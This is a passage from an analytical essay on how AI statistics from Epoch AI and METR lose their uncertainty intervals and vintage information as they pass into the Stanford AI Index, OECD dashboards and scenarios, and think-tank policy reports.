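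Epoch AI's estimate deserves more trust because it models the actual chips and power source. It is still far from certain, since the 246 million hours are based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague", and Epoch AI gives no interval for the emissions. Its summary rounds the electricity to 310 GWh and the emissions to 150,000 tons. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reported about 140,000 tons alongside Epoch AI's figures for electricity and water, so Epoch AI has probably adjusted the estimate since it first appeared. Both organisations seem to have started from the same guess about chip-hours, so an error in that guess would make both results wrong by the same factor.

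The chart's source label lists the AI Index itself and, for the everyday comparisons, a 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues, but not Epoch AI. Two pages earlier, HAI says that its analysis of energy and emissions draws on Epoch AI's data about individual models. HAI explains only in the appendix, hundreds of pages later, that it used those data to work out the chip-hours.

The research chapter puts the emissions from training Grok 4 at "about 72,816 tons", giving five digits despite the "about". HAI adds, for context, that this is more than an average car emits in its lifetime, though it is more than a thousand times as much. The chapter highlight and the takeaway both keep the word "estimated". Lynch keeps it too and compares the total to driving 17,000 cars for a year, but doesn't mention a range or Epoch AI's estimate, which would correspond to about 36,000 cars. At the next layer, one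 passage of AlgeriaTech's article also drops "estimated", stating that "Grok 4's 72,816 tons of CO2 happened once."

The same article gives 29.6 gigawatts as the AI data centre capacity installed by early 2026 and describes it as "not a projection". HAI took this number from Epoch AI. It isn't a projection, but Epoch AI estimated it from chip sales instead of counting installed capacity. Epoch AI added up the rated power of AI chips sold and multiplied the total by about 2.5 to account for cooling and other equipment.

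### Growth rates and doubling times

Epoch AI usually reports growth per year, whereas the Index and the press often prefer doubling times. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(T/12) in T months. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time in months:

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

The reverse conversion is g = 2^(12/T). Readers can use the formula to check whether two reports that use different units describe the same trend.

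The 2025 edition of the Index reported that training compute for notable models was doubling about every five months. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), an article on a defence news site, repeated the claim in September, five months after the next edition came out. The headline credits Stanford's 2025 Index, not Epoch AI. It refers to "notable" models, while the article's summary in search results refers to "frontier" models.

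Doubling every five months means growing 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI has published several growth rates that an analyst might compare with this:

| What is growing | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6×) | 5.9 (5.5–6.4) |
| Training compute of notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× (1.5–11.8×) | 5.6 (3.4–20.5) |
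| Training compute of notable models since 2010, newer estimate | 4.4× | 5.6 |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5× (4–6×) | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) |
| AI chip capacity since 2022 | 3.3× (2.7–4.1×) | 7.0 (5.9–8.4) |
| AI chip capacity sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5× | 9.1 |

The 4.4-fold rate comes from a series covering notable models of every kind since 2010, and the fivefold rate from one covering only the most advanced language models since 2020. Growth of 4.4-fold a year means doubling every 5.6 months, which Epoch AI describes as "roughly every six months". Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months, which rounds to five. In its 2025 claim, the Index therefore names the first series but gives a number that fits the second.

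That doesn't prove that anyone mixed them up. A doubling time rounded to "five months" could be anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 months, which means growth of 4.5 to 6.3 times a year. The top of Epoch AI's earlier interval for notable models, 4.6 times a year, is just inside that range. The Index may have used an older version of the data or measured growth over a shorter period. Determining which explanation is right would require the start date and the unrounded rate.

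Errors from rounding the doubling time to whole months compound. Over five years, training compute grows 4,096-fold if it doubles every five months, 1,024-fold if it doubles every six, and about 1,650-fold at the unrounded rate of 4.4-fold a year. An analyst who projects the trend to 2031 from a rounded doubling time could thus be wrong by a factor of two or more, before considering any uncertainty in the data.

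The 2026 edition's discussion of training compute gives no doubling time, but Stanford HAI writes in the chapter's overview that "the computing power behind these models" has grown about 3.3 times a year. That rate is for all the AI chips sold worldwide, not for the computing power used to train a model. A reader who compared it with the previous edition's doubling time of "five months" would conclude that growth in training compute had slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.3-fold a year, even though the two numbers measure different things.

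## What happens when the source data are revised

Two editions of the AI Index can be hard to compare even when they measure the same thing, because Epoch AI keeps revising its data about past years. Each edition prints Epoch AI's data as it stood on a particular date, which statisticians call a vintage. A briefing writer who takes last year's number from last year's edition and this year's from the new one is mixing two vintages.

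### Notable models

Stanford HAI writes in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that releases of notable models fell in all major geographic areas, but comparing its figures with those in the 2025 edition suggests that American output rose by a quarter and Chinese output doubled. The 2025 edition lists 61 notable models for 2024, including 40 from the United States and 15 from China. The 2026 edition lists 95 for 2025, including 50 from the United States and 30 from China.

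HAI's statement is correct for the revised data. By February 2026, Epoch AI's list for 2024 had grown from 61 models to 98, so the 95 models listed for 2025 were a small decline. HAI doesn't print the revised 2024 figure for each country. But if both countries' counts fell in 2025, the revised 2024 counts must have been at least 51 for the United States and 31 for China. Epoch AI had therefore more than doubled its count of Chinese models for 2024 in under a year.

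The revision also lowers the ratio of US to Chinese notable models in 2024. On the first count, the United States produced 2.7 for every Chinese one that year, and in 2025 the ratio was 1.7, so China seems to have caught up quickly. But if China had at least 31 of the 98 models, the United States had about 67 at most, or 2.2 for every Chinese model. The US maximum could be slightly higher, because HAI counts a model for both countries if its authors come from both. At least part of China's apparent gain in 2025 therefore arose because the first 2024 count left out models that Epoch AI had not yet listed as notable.

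Both editions also chart how developers released their models, and the charts show a total for every year since 2014.

| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 | +1 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 | +1 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
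| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |
| 2025 | – | 95 | – |

HAI cautions that these totals may differ from others in the chapter because Epoch AI hasn't classified every model by type of release. For the newest year in each edition, these totals match the counts by sector.

The AI Index's 2025 edition reported that the number of notable models fell by 42% from 2023 to 2024 (105 to 61). The 2026 edition puts the fall between the same two years at 18% (119 to 98). The AI Index had suggested several reasons for the steeper fall, including larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new modelling approaches. It added that Epoch AI might have overlooked models from countries that get less coverage. Revisions have since reduced the drop it was trying to explain from 44 models to 21.

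### Late additions and changes in the rules

Late additions probably account for much of the increase in recent years. Epoch AI's staff add entries almost daily, including older models they have newly identified as notable, according to *Database updates*. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months, according to *Inclusion*, Epoch AI's documentation page on what qualifies for the database. A paper can also pass the citation threshold years after publication. The latest year in each edition is therefore the least complete, and the revisions get smaller with age, from 61% for 2024 to 13% for 2023, 6% for 2022 and 4% for 2021.

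But late additions can't explain why the count for every year from 2016 to 2020 fell, by 26 models in total, or why Google's count fell. The 2025 edition lists 187 notable Google models from 2014 to 2024. The 2026 edition lists 191 from 2014 to 2025, but 12 of those date from 2025, leaving 179 for the earlier years. Epoch AI evidently removed some models from the notable list. A reader who checked only the ten-year total for 2014 to 2023 would miss this, because that total fell only from 611 to 609.

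A change in Epoch AI's criteria for notable models would produce this pattern. In early 2024 Epoch AI called a model notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, improved on the best result in a recognised benchmark, was historically important or had many users. By June 2026 the citation threshold had risen to 5,000, and a model could also qualify if it cost over $1 million to train. The higher threshold would mostly remove older academic models, and the cost rule would mostly add recent commercial ones.

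The cost threshold rises over time. A model must have cost at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, if that comes to more than $1 million. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which cost an estimated $192 million, would put the threshold at $1.9 million.

It is unclear whether Epoch AI changed the rules between the two editions. Its changelog doesn't mention the new thresholds, and its dataset page, *AI Models*, still has the old figure of 1,000 citations, although it also lists the million-dollar criterion. Both editions of the Index describe notable models in terms of technical advances, historical significance and citations, without mentioning cost.

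An analyst could largely settle the question by comparing old and new copies of the whole database. Models that appear only in the new copy are late additions, and Epoch AI has reclassified any model that appears in both copies but has gained or lost its notable status. Epoch AI records which criteria each notable model met, so the analyst could also count how many newly notable models qualified only because of their cost.

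In both editions, HAI warns in the footnote giving the snapshot date that yearly counts "might not exactly match" those in the previous report. This is a weak warning for an increase of 61%. The footnote also mentions only additions to Epoch AI's database, so it gives readers no reason to expect some counts to fall. HAI doesn't print the old counts beside the new ones or warn that the latest year's count is likely to change most.

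The 2025 AI Index explains in another, more useful footnote that a count of zero academic models doesn't mean universities produced none, since academic work can take years to gain recognition. The same caution applies to the total for the latest year, but the footnote covers only the academic count.

### The date when training text runs out

Unlike a count of past models, which becomes more complete with time, a forecast goes out of date. In three successive editions, the Index has reported an Epoch AI forecast of when language model developers will have used all the suitable human-written text.

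Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, made the original forecast for Epoch AI by comparing the growth of training datasets with the growth of the available stock. If a dataset of size D grows by a factor of g each year, and a stock of size S by a factor of s, the dataset catches up after this many years:

years = ln(S/D) / ln(g/s)

The first version of the full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), put the largest language datasets at 2 × 10¹² words, growing by more than 50% a year, and the total stock of text at between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ words, growing by about 7% a year. With dataset growth of exactly 50%, the formula gives 10.5 years for the smallest stock and 31 years for the largest, so the text would run out between 2033 and 2053. The paper's own range was 2030 to 2050. Because datasets grow exponentially, a thousandfold range in the stock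 produces a range of only about 20 years in the date.

High-quality text, the kind that developers usually train on, was much scarcer and would run out sooner. Extending the historical trend in dataset size gave a median date of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to September 2025. A second projection, based on how much computing power developers would have, gave a median of early 2024 and an interval from March 2023 to April 2025. Villalobos and colleagues warned that all their conclusions relied on the "unrealistic assumptions" that current trends would continue and that nobody would find much more efficient ways to use data. They averaged the guesses of some Epoch AI staff to estimate only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI models by 2040.

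In April 2024, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* reprinted the medians and 90% intervals in a table, but the accompanying text omits the intervals and states that researchers could use up high-quality language data "by 2024". HAI left out the 20% estimate and the warning about unrealistic assumptions. It also labelled the source "Epoch, 2023", although the forecast dated from November 2022.

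By then Epoch AI had revised the forecast. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024), an article on the news site Semafor, reported that the "Stanford study" had made headlines that week by predicting that text could run out within months. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Quach that his organisation had already adjusted its predictions and expected there to be enough public data "five or six years from now". HAI had copied the published numbers accurately, but it would have had to ask Epoch AI to learn that they were out of date.

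Epoch AI published its revision seven weeks later, on 6 June 2024. *Will we run out of data?* estimates the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI moved its central estimate of when developers would have used all of it from 2024 to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Epoch AI attributed the change to a new method and two recent findings. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of good text five times larger. They had also found that a model could train on the same text several times without much loss, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

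Together, the two findings made the estimated stock 10 to 25 times larger. Sevilla had told Quach that training datasets were growing by 200% a year, or tripling annually. At that rate, the formula gives two to three extra years for the larger stock, which accounts for more than half of the four-year shift.

The date also depends on how developers train their models. Many overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Epoch AI calculated that developers would use up the stock of text by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of five, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Meta had overtrained one of its Llama 3 models by a factor of ten.

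The 2025 edition of the AI Index covers most of this well. It gives the new projected years with the 80% interval, mentions the old prediction, and explains both overtraining and the reasons for the revision. But it says the new projections "differ slightly" from the earlier estimates, although the ranges for high-quality text don't overlap. The old 90% intervals both ended in 2025, and the new 80% interval begins in 2026. The 2025 edition also doesn't mention that the previous one printed the old forecast after Epoch AI had changed its mind.

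A year later, Stanford HAI reduced the forecast to one sentence, writing that, in Epoch AI's projection, the depletion date could fall between 2026 and 2032 "under certain assumptions". The sentence omits the 80% probability, the central date of 2028 and the fact that the forecast was by then almost two years old. Readers can't tell that Epoch AI had left a one-in-five chance of a date outside the range, and may take 2026 and 2032 to be the earliest and latest possible dates.

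The forecasters' own abstract for the conference version, *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), also gives the range 2026 to 2032 without the 80% probability. An intermediary who reads only that abstract can't pass the probability on.

The 2022 and 2024 versions of the forecast share a single online preprint record. Someone who follows a 2023 briefing's reference to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) will therefore find an abstract with the newer forecast dates, and may conclude that the briefing misquoted its source.

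### How economic statistics handle revisions

Government statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because they publish economic figures before all the data are in. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. It calls the first the "advance" estimate, so users know to expect changes. It revises the figures again in annual updates.

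The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its revisions together with its new numbers. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. In the same release, it cut its figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000, and for May from 144,000 to 19,000. Someone who compared July with the first estimate for June would have thought job growth had halved, when on the revised data it had risen fivefold. The release included both the old and new figures, so readers could avoid this mistake.

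Statistical agencies also announce changes to their definitions and recalculate past data to match. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count research and development as investment in 2013, it revised GDP back to 1929. It also separated the effect of new definitions from the effect of better data. Readers can't make that separation for notable models using only the two editions of the Index.

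Old versions of many economic series also remain available in ALFRED, a public archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where users can look up the data as they stood on a past date. Readers can therefore judge old advice by the data available when it was written. By that standard, an official who wrote in mid-2025 that releases of notable models had fallen by two fifths was correctly reading what was then the latest Index.

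The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes revision triangles, tables that show what each successive release reported for each period. Three editions of the Index provide enough data for a small revision triangle. The total for 2023 in the first column is the sum of Stanford HAI's counts by sector.

| Models released in | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
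| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 |

Each row shows how the count for one year has grown, and each column shows the counts from a single edition, which makes the years easier to compare. Someone who takes every number from the edition that first reported it is reading the table diagonally and gets 89, 61 and 95. Those figures suggest a slump and a strong recovery that appear in none of the columns. For China, the first-reported counts are 15, 15 and 30, which look like a leap in 2025, although the revised count for 2024 was already above 30.

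Statisticians use these triangles to check whether first estimates tend to be too high or too low. Both first counts here were too low and rose by 18% and 61% in the next edition. If the 2025 count rises by 18% and the 2024 count rises by 13%, as the 2023 count did in its second revision, they will reach 112 and 111. The overall decline for 2025 in HAI's data is only three models, so the next edition could easily turn it into an increase.

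## How the OECD uses outside data in dashboards, indicators and scenarios

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes much of its AI data in live dashboards on its website, OECD.AI. New values replace old ones there, whereas the AI Index comes out in dated editions that readers can compare. The dashboards mostly redisplay data from outside suppliers, but two other OECD products change the data far more. The AI Capability Indicators reduce test results and expert opinion to levels from 1 to 5, and a working paper from February 2026 turns trends from Epoch AI and METR into four scenarios for 2030.

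### Dashboards built on outside data

Officials can use OECD.AI to look up how many AI papers a country publishes, how much venture capital AI companies raise, what AI models cost to use and where cloud companies offer AI chips. The OECD publishes a methodological note on each subject. None of the four mentions Epoch AI or METR, so officials have to look elsewhere for data on training compute and time horizons.

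| Subject | Where the data come from | What the note discloses about dates and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | OpenAlex, an open database of publications | Reasons for a drop in the 2024 data |
| Venture capital | Preqin, a private data company | Nothing |
| Model prices and quality | Cloud companies' websites; Artificial Analysis, Hugging Face and Livebench for quality | "Updated regularly", with no dates |
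| AI chips in the cloud | Seven cloud companies | A warning about comparing versions |

In its *OpenAlex* note, the OECD attributes the 2024 drop mostly to one-off changes and temporary gaps in the data. Someone who sees only the chart could instead conclude that AI research shrank that year. The OECD also discloses that OpenAlex has authors' affiliations for only about 51% of AI papers, so its counts of collaboration between countries may be too low.

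The note also gives enough detail for readers to find problems in the method. To rate a paper's quality, the OECD divides its citations by the difference between the coming year and the year of publication. Scores up to 0.828 are low and scores above 0.946 are high. In 2026, a paper from 2024 scores 0.67 with two citations and 1.0 with three, so the third citation moves it from low to high. No paper published in 2022 or later can score medium that year, however many citations it has.

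Preqin collects the data on venture capital deals, the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia processes them, and the OECD analyses the result. According to its *Preqin data* note, the OECD identifies AI start-ups from Preqin's own categories and from keywords such as "machine learning" in company descriptions. The note doesn't mention revisions, but in a policy brief on AI investment the OECD warns that Preqin often adds deals late, particularly small ones. Figures in the brief may therefore come to differ from those on the live dashboard.

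The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) attributes its headline figure to "new OECD analysis of VC data", which names neither Preqin nor the Slovenian institute. The 61% is $258.7 billion out of $427.1 billion. If Preqin later added $20 billion of small deals, 40% of it in AI, the share would still be about 60%, so late additions are unlikely to change the headline much. The OECD also attributes about 56% of AI investment, or $124 billion, to American investors, which implies a total of only $221 billion. The $37 billion difference may be deals whose investors Preqin couldn't assign to a country.

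The dashboard on AI chips grew out of research with Oxford University Innovation, but the OECD now collects the data itself by querying the cloud companies' systems. It rates each availability zone, the smallest location a cloud customer can choose, by the best AI chip on offer there. The OECD's *AI compute* note warns that the data show which chips are available but not how many, so a zone with a few Nvidia A100s gets the same top rating as one with thousands of the much newer B300s. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents measure the amount of computing power instead, so a country could do well on one measure and badly on the other. The OECD's list also puts Google's TPU v3 chip in both the top tier and the one below.

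For models that produce text, the OECD's *AIKoD data* note gives this formula for the price of use:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × reasoning coefficient

The coefficient is meant to account for the hidden tokens that a reasoning model generates before it answers and that the customer pays for. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and generates four output tokens for every one it displays. The coefficient should be 4, which gives a price of $11.50. But the note describes the coefficient as the ratio of displayed tokens to all output tokens, which would make it 0.25 and the price about $2.13, less than the $4 for a model that doesn't reason at all. The OECD probably wrote the ratio upside down, but outsiders can't easily check because the database is internal.

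An OECD chart based on Artificial Analysis data is much better labelled. It shows the cheapest models at each level of quality in January 2025 and April 2026, and the note below it lists the supplier, the paper describing the method and both dates.

The OECD warns on its *AI Compute* page that its dashboards may use different sources and methods from its research, so two OECD figures on the same subject may not match. The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) introduced in February, combines some of the dashboards' indicators with new ones to measure national AI capabilities.

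### Levels instead of measurements

The AI Capability Indicators compare AI with nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the procedure. The OECD worked with 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts to divide each ability into five levels of increasing difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The group then looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly and reliably. It used good tests where they existed, drew on competitions and studies of individual systems elsewhere, and filled the remaining gaps with expert judgement. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024.

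AI reached level 3 in four abilities (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and level 2 in the other five. An education ministry can use these ratings more easily than a benchmark score because each level comes with a description of what AI can do. The scales are based on human abilities, which change little from year to year, so the OECD doesn't need a new scale whenever AI masters a benchmark.

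But the level doesn't show how good the evidence is. Computer vision and creativity are both rated 3, although researchers have tested computer vision for decades and the OECD acknowledges that creativity lacks formal assessments. Neither rating comes with an interval or any indication of how far the experts disagreed. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The 3 for knowledge, learning and memory combines an excellent ability to retrieve facts with very little ability to keep learning after training. To trace a rating to its evidence, a reader must consult a separate OECD technical report, which covers all nine scales and a draft scale for consciousness that the OECD left out.

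The levels rank performance, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. AI might need far more progress to get from level 4 to level 5 than from level 2 to level 3, so an average across the nine abilities would have no clear meaning.

A level also doesn't show when the rating was made. The OECD settled the ratings in November 2024, published them in mid-2025 and planned a first update for early 2026. Citing them in a briefing as "the OECD's 2025 ratings" makes them sound newer than they are, and the OECD's own staff came close to doing this in their work on 2030.

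### From trends to four scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the Capability Indicators to describe AI in four scenarios: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. For each scenario, it lists every ability's 2030 level and the change "from 2025", but it calculates that change from the November 2024 ratings. In Progress Stalls, all nine abilities therefore stay at their 2024 levels, although the paper also describes AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Progress Slows, five of the nine abilities improve by less than a level, so their ratings don't change.

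Hobbs and colleagues take most of their figures on the growth of AI directly from Epoch AI. They report, without uncertainty intervals, that since 2010 frontier models' parameters have grown 2.4-fold a year, their training data 2.6-fold and their training compute more than fourfold. They cite Epoch AI's data on notable models, and its series for those models also starts in 2010, so they probably substituted "frontier" for "notable", much as Stanford HAI did in its takeaways. For the fall in the cost of running AI models, they cite the 2025 AI Index, which adds another intermediary between the original data and policymakers.

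The reference list gives only "2025" as the date of access to Epoch AI's database. For OpenAI's prices, Hobbs and colleagues link to archived copies of the web page from specific days in March 2025. They should have done the same for Epoch AI's database, because it changes constantly.

The OECD keeps one range, an estimate that better algorithms produced 5–40% of the gains in language models' performance between 2012 and 2023. It is less careful about the compute that developers use to train models to reason. According to the text, this compute grows tenfold a year, but according to the note under the accompanying chart, OpenAI increased it tenfold in four months, which would be a thousandfold a year.

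METR's time horizons have a similar problem. Hobbs and colleagues give GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes in the text and 137 minutes in a table, and omit METR's interval in both places. METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so the 217 probably came from running the "2" and "17" together.

The projections for 2030 have a more serious problem. METR measures tasks in human working time, but Hobbs and colleagues convert minutes into calendar days and months, counting 24 hours in a day and 43,830 minutes in a month. Someone working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that many minutes. The table shows Hobbs and colleagues' projections for software engineering at a 50% success rate. The working hours for the middle two scenarios are reconstructed from the paper's starting value and assumptions.

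| Scenario | Assumption about METR's seven-month doubling time | Task length in 2030, as printed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | about 57 hours |
| Progress Continues | No change | 24 days | about 585 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | more than 1 month | more than 730 hours |

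The 585 hours in the Progress Continues scenario are eight doublings of 137 minutes, or almost 15 weeks of full-time work. Most readers would take "24 days" to mean about a month of work. Hobbs and colleagues seem to have read it that way too, since they describe AI in this scenario as doing tasks that take a person roughly a month. The paper's chart could also mislead readers because it shows horizons at an 80% success rate, which they estimate to be five to ten times shorter.

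The projections also depend heavily on the assumed changes in the doubling time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% acceleration "relatively arbitrary". With 30% acceleration, Progress Accelerates arrives in 2027, with 3% in 2034, and with none in 2037. The 10% formula also makes the time horizon infinite in 2031, because if the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7/0.1 = 70 months. The paper avoids this by not extrapolating time horizons beyond a month.

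The choice of scenario depends on which doubling time is used. The seven-month figure covers models since 2019. METR published its newer figure of 131 days after October 2025, the cutoff for the evidence Hobbs and colleagues used. At the newer rate, 137 minutes would grow to about nine years of full-time work by mid-2030. On this measure, simply extending METR's newer trend would put AI in Progress Accelerates rather than Progress Continues.

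### Probabilities and the disclaimer

Hobbs and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and decline to assign them probabilities because the future of AI is so uncertain. They don't use forecasts from Metaculus or the AI Futures Project. They interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and had a larger OECD expert group review the scenarios. They didn't ask for a probability in any of the interview questions printed in the annex.

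Near the end of the paper, Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts expected performance in 2030 to match the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The executive summary says they agreed that the evidence couldn't rule out any scenario and had little confidence in their own predictions, but it omits that they leaned towards the middle scenarios. An official who reads only the summary has no reason to consider a plateau less likely than steady progress.

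The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has a disclaimer on its second page that it should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD or its members. Six pages later, however, the executive summary attributes the scenarios to the organisation with the words "The OECD has developed". On its web page for the paper, the OECD calls it "OECD's AI trajectories report" and adds that it feeds into the International AI Safety Report 2026, whose writing team also gave input to the paper. The paper's licence requires anyone who adapts it to include a version of the disclaimer, but anyone who cites it only has to name the work. A briefing writer who follows the OECD's own example will probably write "the OECD expects", which wrongly presents the scenarios as expectations and attributes them to the OECD.

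### Whether scenarios are a good way to convey uncertainty

Officials can easily drop an interval and keep the number in the middle, but they would find it harder to reduce four named scenarios to one. A minister who remembers only one thing from the paper may well remember that AI in 2030 could be anywhere from roughly today's level to beyond human ability.

Scenarios can also cover kinds of uncertainty that published intervals leave out. METR's interval for a model can't show whether investment will collapse or a new training method will appear before 2030, but Hobbs and colleagues discuss both possibilities. They also include variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as AI that reasons well but can't remember what it learns. A government can use such scenarios to check whether a policy would work in several futures. The UK government has produced its own scenarios for 2030.

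The paper gives no probabilities for its four scenarios, which is a serious drawback when governments decide how much to spend. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 5% chance. The paper doesn't help an official decide whether the chance is 1% or 30%, and someone who treats the four scenarios as equally likely will put it at 25%.

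The scenarios are also hard to judge afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues allow for everything from a plateau to superintelligence and say their list isn't exhaustive, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove them wrong. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, can grade its old predictions because it predicted particular outcomes.

They could have asked each of the nine experts for a probability for each scenario and printed all the answers. They could reasonably reply that these probabilities would look more precise than they were, since the experts had little confidence in their own predictions, but printing every answer would have shown both the uncertainty and the disagreement. Even without published probabilities, officials who set a budget for AI risks have to guess how likely those risks are.

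The task lengths keep some connection to the data because readers can compare them with each new METR result, which would have been useful as soon as the paper came out. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI systems of 2030 succeed half the time on software tasks of about 4.6 hours. By the end of January 2026, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already 5 hours 20 minutes. Progress could still stall before 2030, but probably at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues describe.

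## How CSET, RAND and other think tanks turn data into policy advice

Think tanks recommend policies, while an OECD dashboard only shows officials data, such as what AI costs to use or where its chips are. A think tank starts with a question that a government has to answer, such as how many AI chips to let other countries buy. It takes a trend from a source group, extends it over the years the policy would cover, and recommends an action. The trend becomes a premise of the argument, and few readers go back to check it.

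An early example is *AI and Compute* (2022), by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They started with OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. If that growth continued, training a single model would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States within a few years. They concluded that growth had to slow, and advised policymakers to invest in skilled people as well as computing power.

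The urgency of that advice depended on how fast training compute was growing. A model that costs $10 million would have to double in cost about 21 times to match a $21 trillion economy. That takes six years at OpenAI's rate of nearly twelvefold a year, but more than ten at the 5.9-month doubling time that Epoch AI later estimated for notable models, even if chips never get cheaper. Lohn and Musser were right that growth at OpenAI's rate couldn't last. But frontier training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year, so a government that neglected computing power because of the paper would have acted too soon.

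### Three reports and their borrowed numbers

Three newer reports use data from Epoch AI, and two also use data from METR. Egan (2025) wrote *Global Compute and National Security* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. The report advises the US government to keep the largest training runs in the United States and closely allied countries, and to offer other partners "subfrontier" computing power, which is too little to train the most advanced models.

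*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe, examines whether Europe is ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. It calls for the President of the European Commission to commission a report on how to prepare. RAND Europe is part of RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government.

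In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND in the United States review the methods people use to forecast AGI. They advise officials to plan for a range of possible dates.

| Report | Borrowed figure | Date of the data | Interval at the source | What readers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Doubling time of notable models' training compute | 9 May 2025 | 5.5–6.4 months (90%) | 5.5 months in the text, 6 in a caption |
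| CNAS | Time for better algorithms to halve the compute a model needs | 2024 | 5–14 months (95%) | 8 months |
| RAND Europe | Yearly growth in frontier training compute | 2024 | 4–6× (90%) | 5× |
| RAND | Yearly growth in frontier training compute | 9 December 2025 | 4–6× since 2020 (90%) | 4–6× since 2010, with no probability |
| RAND | Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon | December 2025 | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min (95%) | "nearly five hours" |

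Some of these intervals come from earlier or later estimates than the borrowed figure. Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024 gives the interval of 5.5 to 6.4 months, and its current summary page gives the interval in the RAND Europe row.

Egan's two doubling times are equivalent to 4.5-fold and fourfold growth a year. The difference doesn't affect the advice, since a country needs far more chips each year to stay at the frontier either way. The report also puts Grok 4 at 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which was Epoch AI's estimate at the time. Epoch AI now estimates about 5 × 10²⁶, a small change compared with the usual uncertainty in such estimates.

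The eight-month figure matters more. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, which gives an interval of about 5 to 14 months. If the United States let a partner build a data centre with a tenth of the computing power needed for today's best model, better algorithms alone would let the partner match that model after about 27 months at the central estimate, with a range from 17 months to almost four years. Egan's advice to offer partners less than frontier computing power holds across that range, but how much less is safe depends on which end is closer to the truth. A negotiator who reads only "eight months" won't know about this uncertainty.

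Negele and colleagues use the same eight months. They report that "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows around 15-fold a year, and cite earlier work by Daan Juijn, one of their own lead authors. The figure is close to what their other numbers imply:

5 × 2^(12/8) = 14.1

Effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year using the lowest values from both intervals, and about 32-fold using the highest. Both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Even at these extremes, a thousandfold increase would take between 2.0 and 3.5 years, compared with 2.6 at the central rate. This difference hardly matters to people who think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

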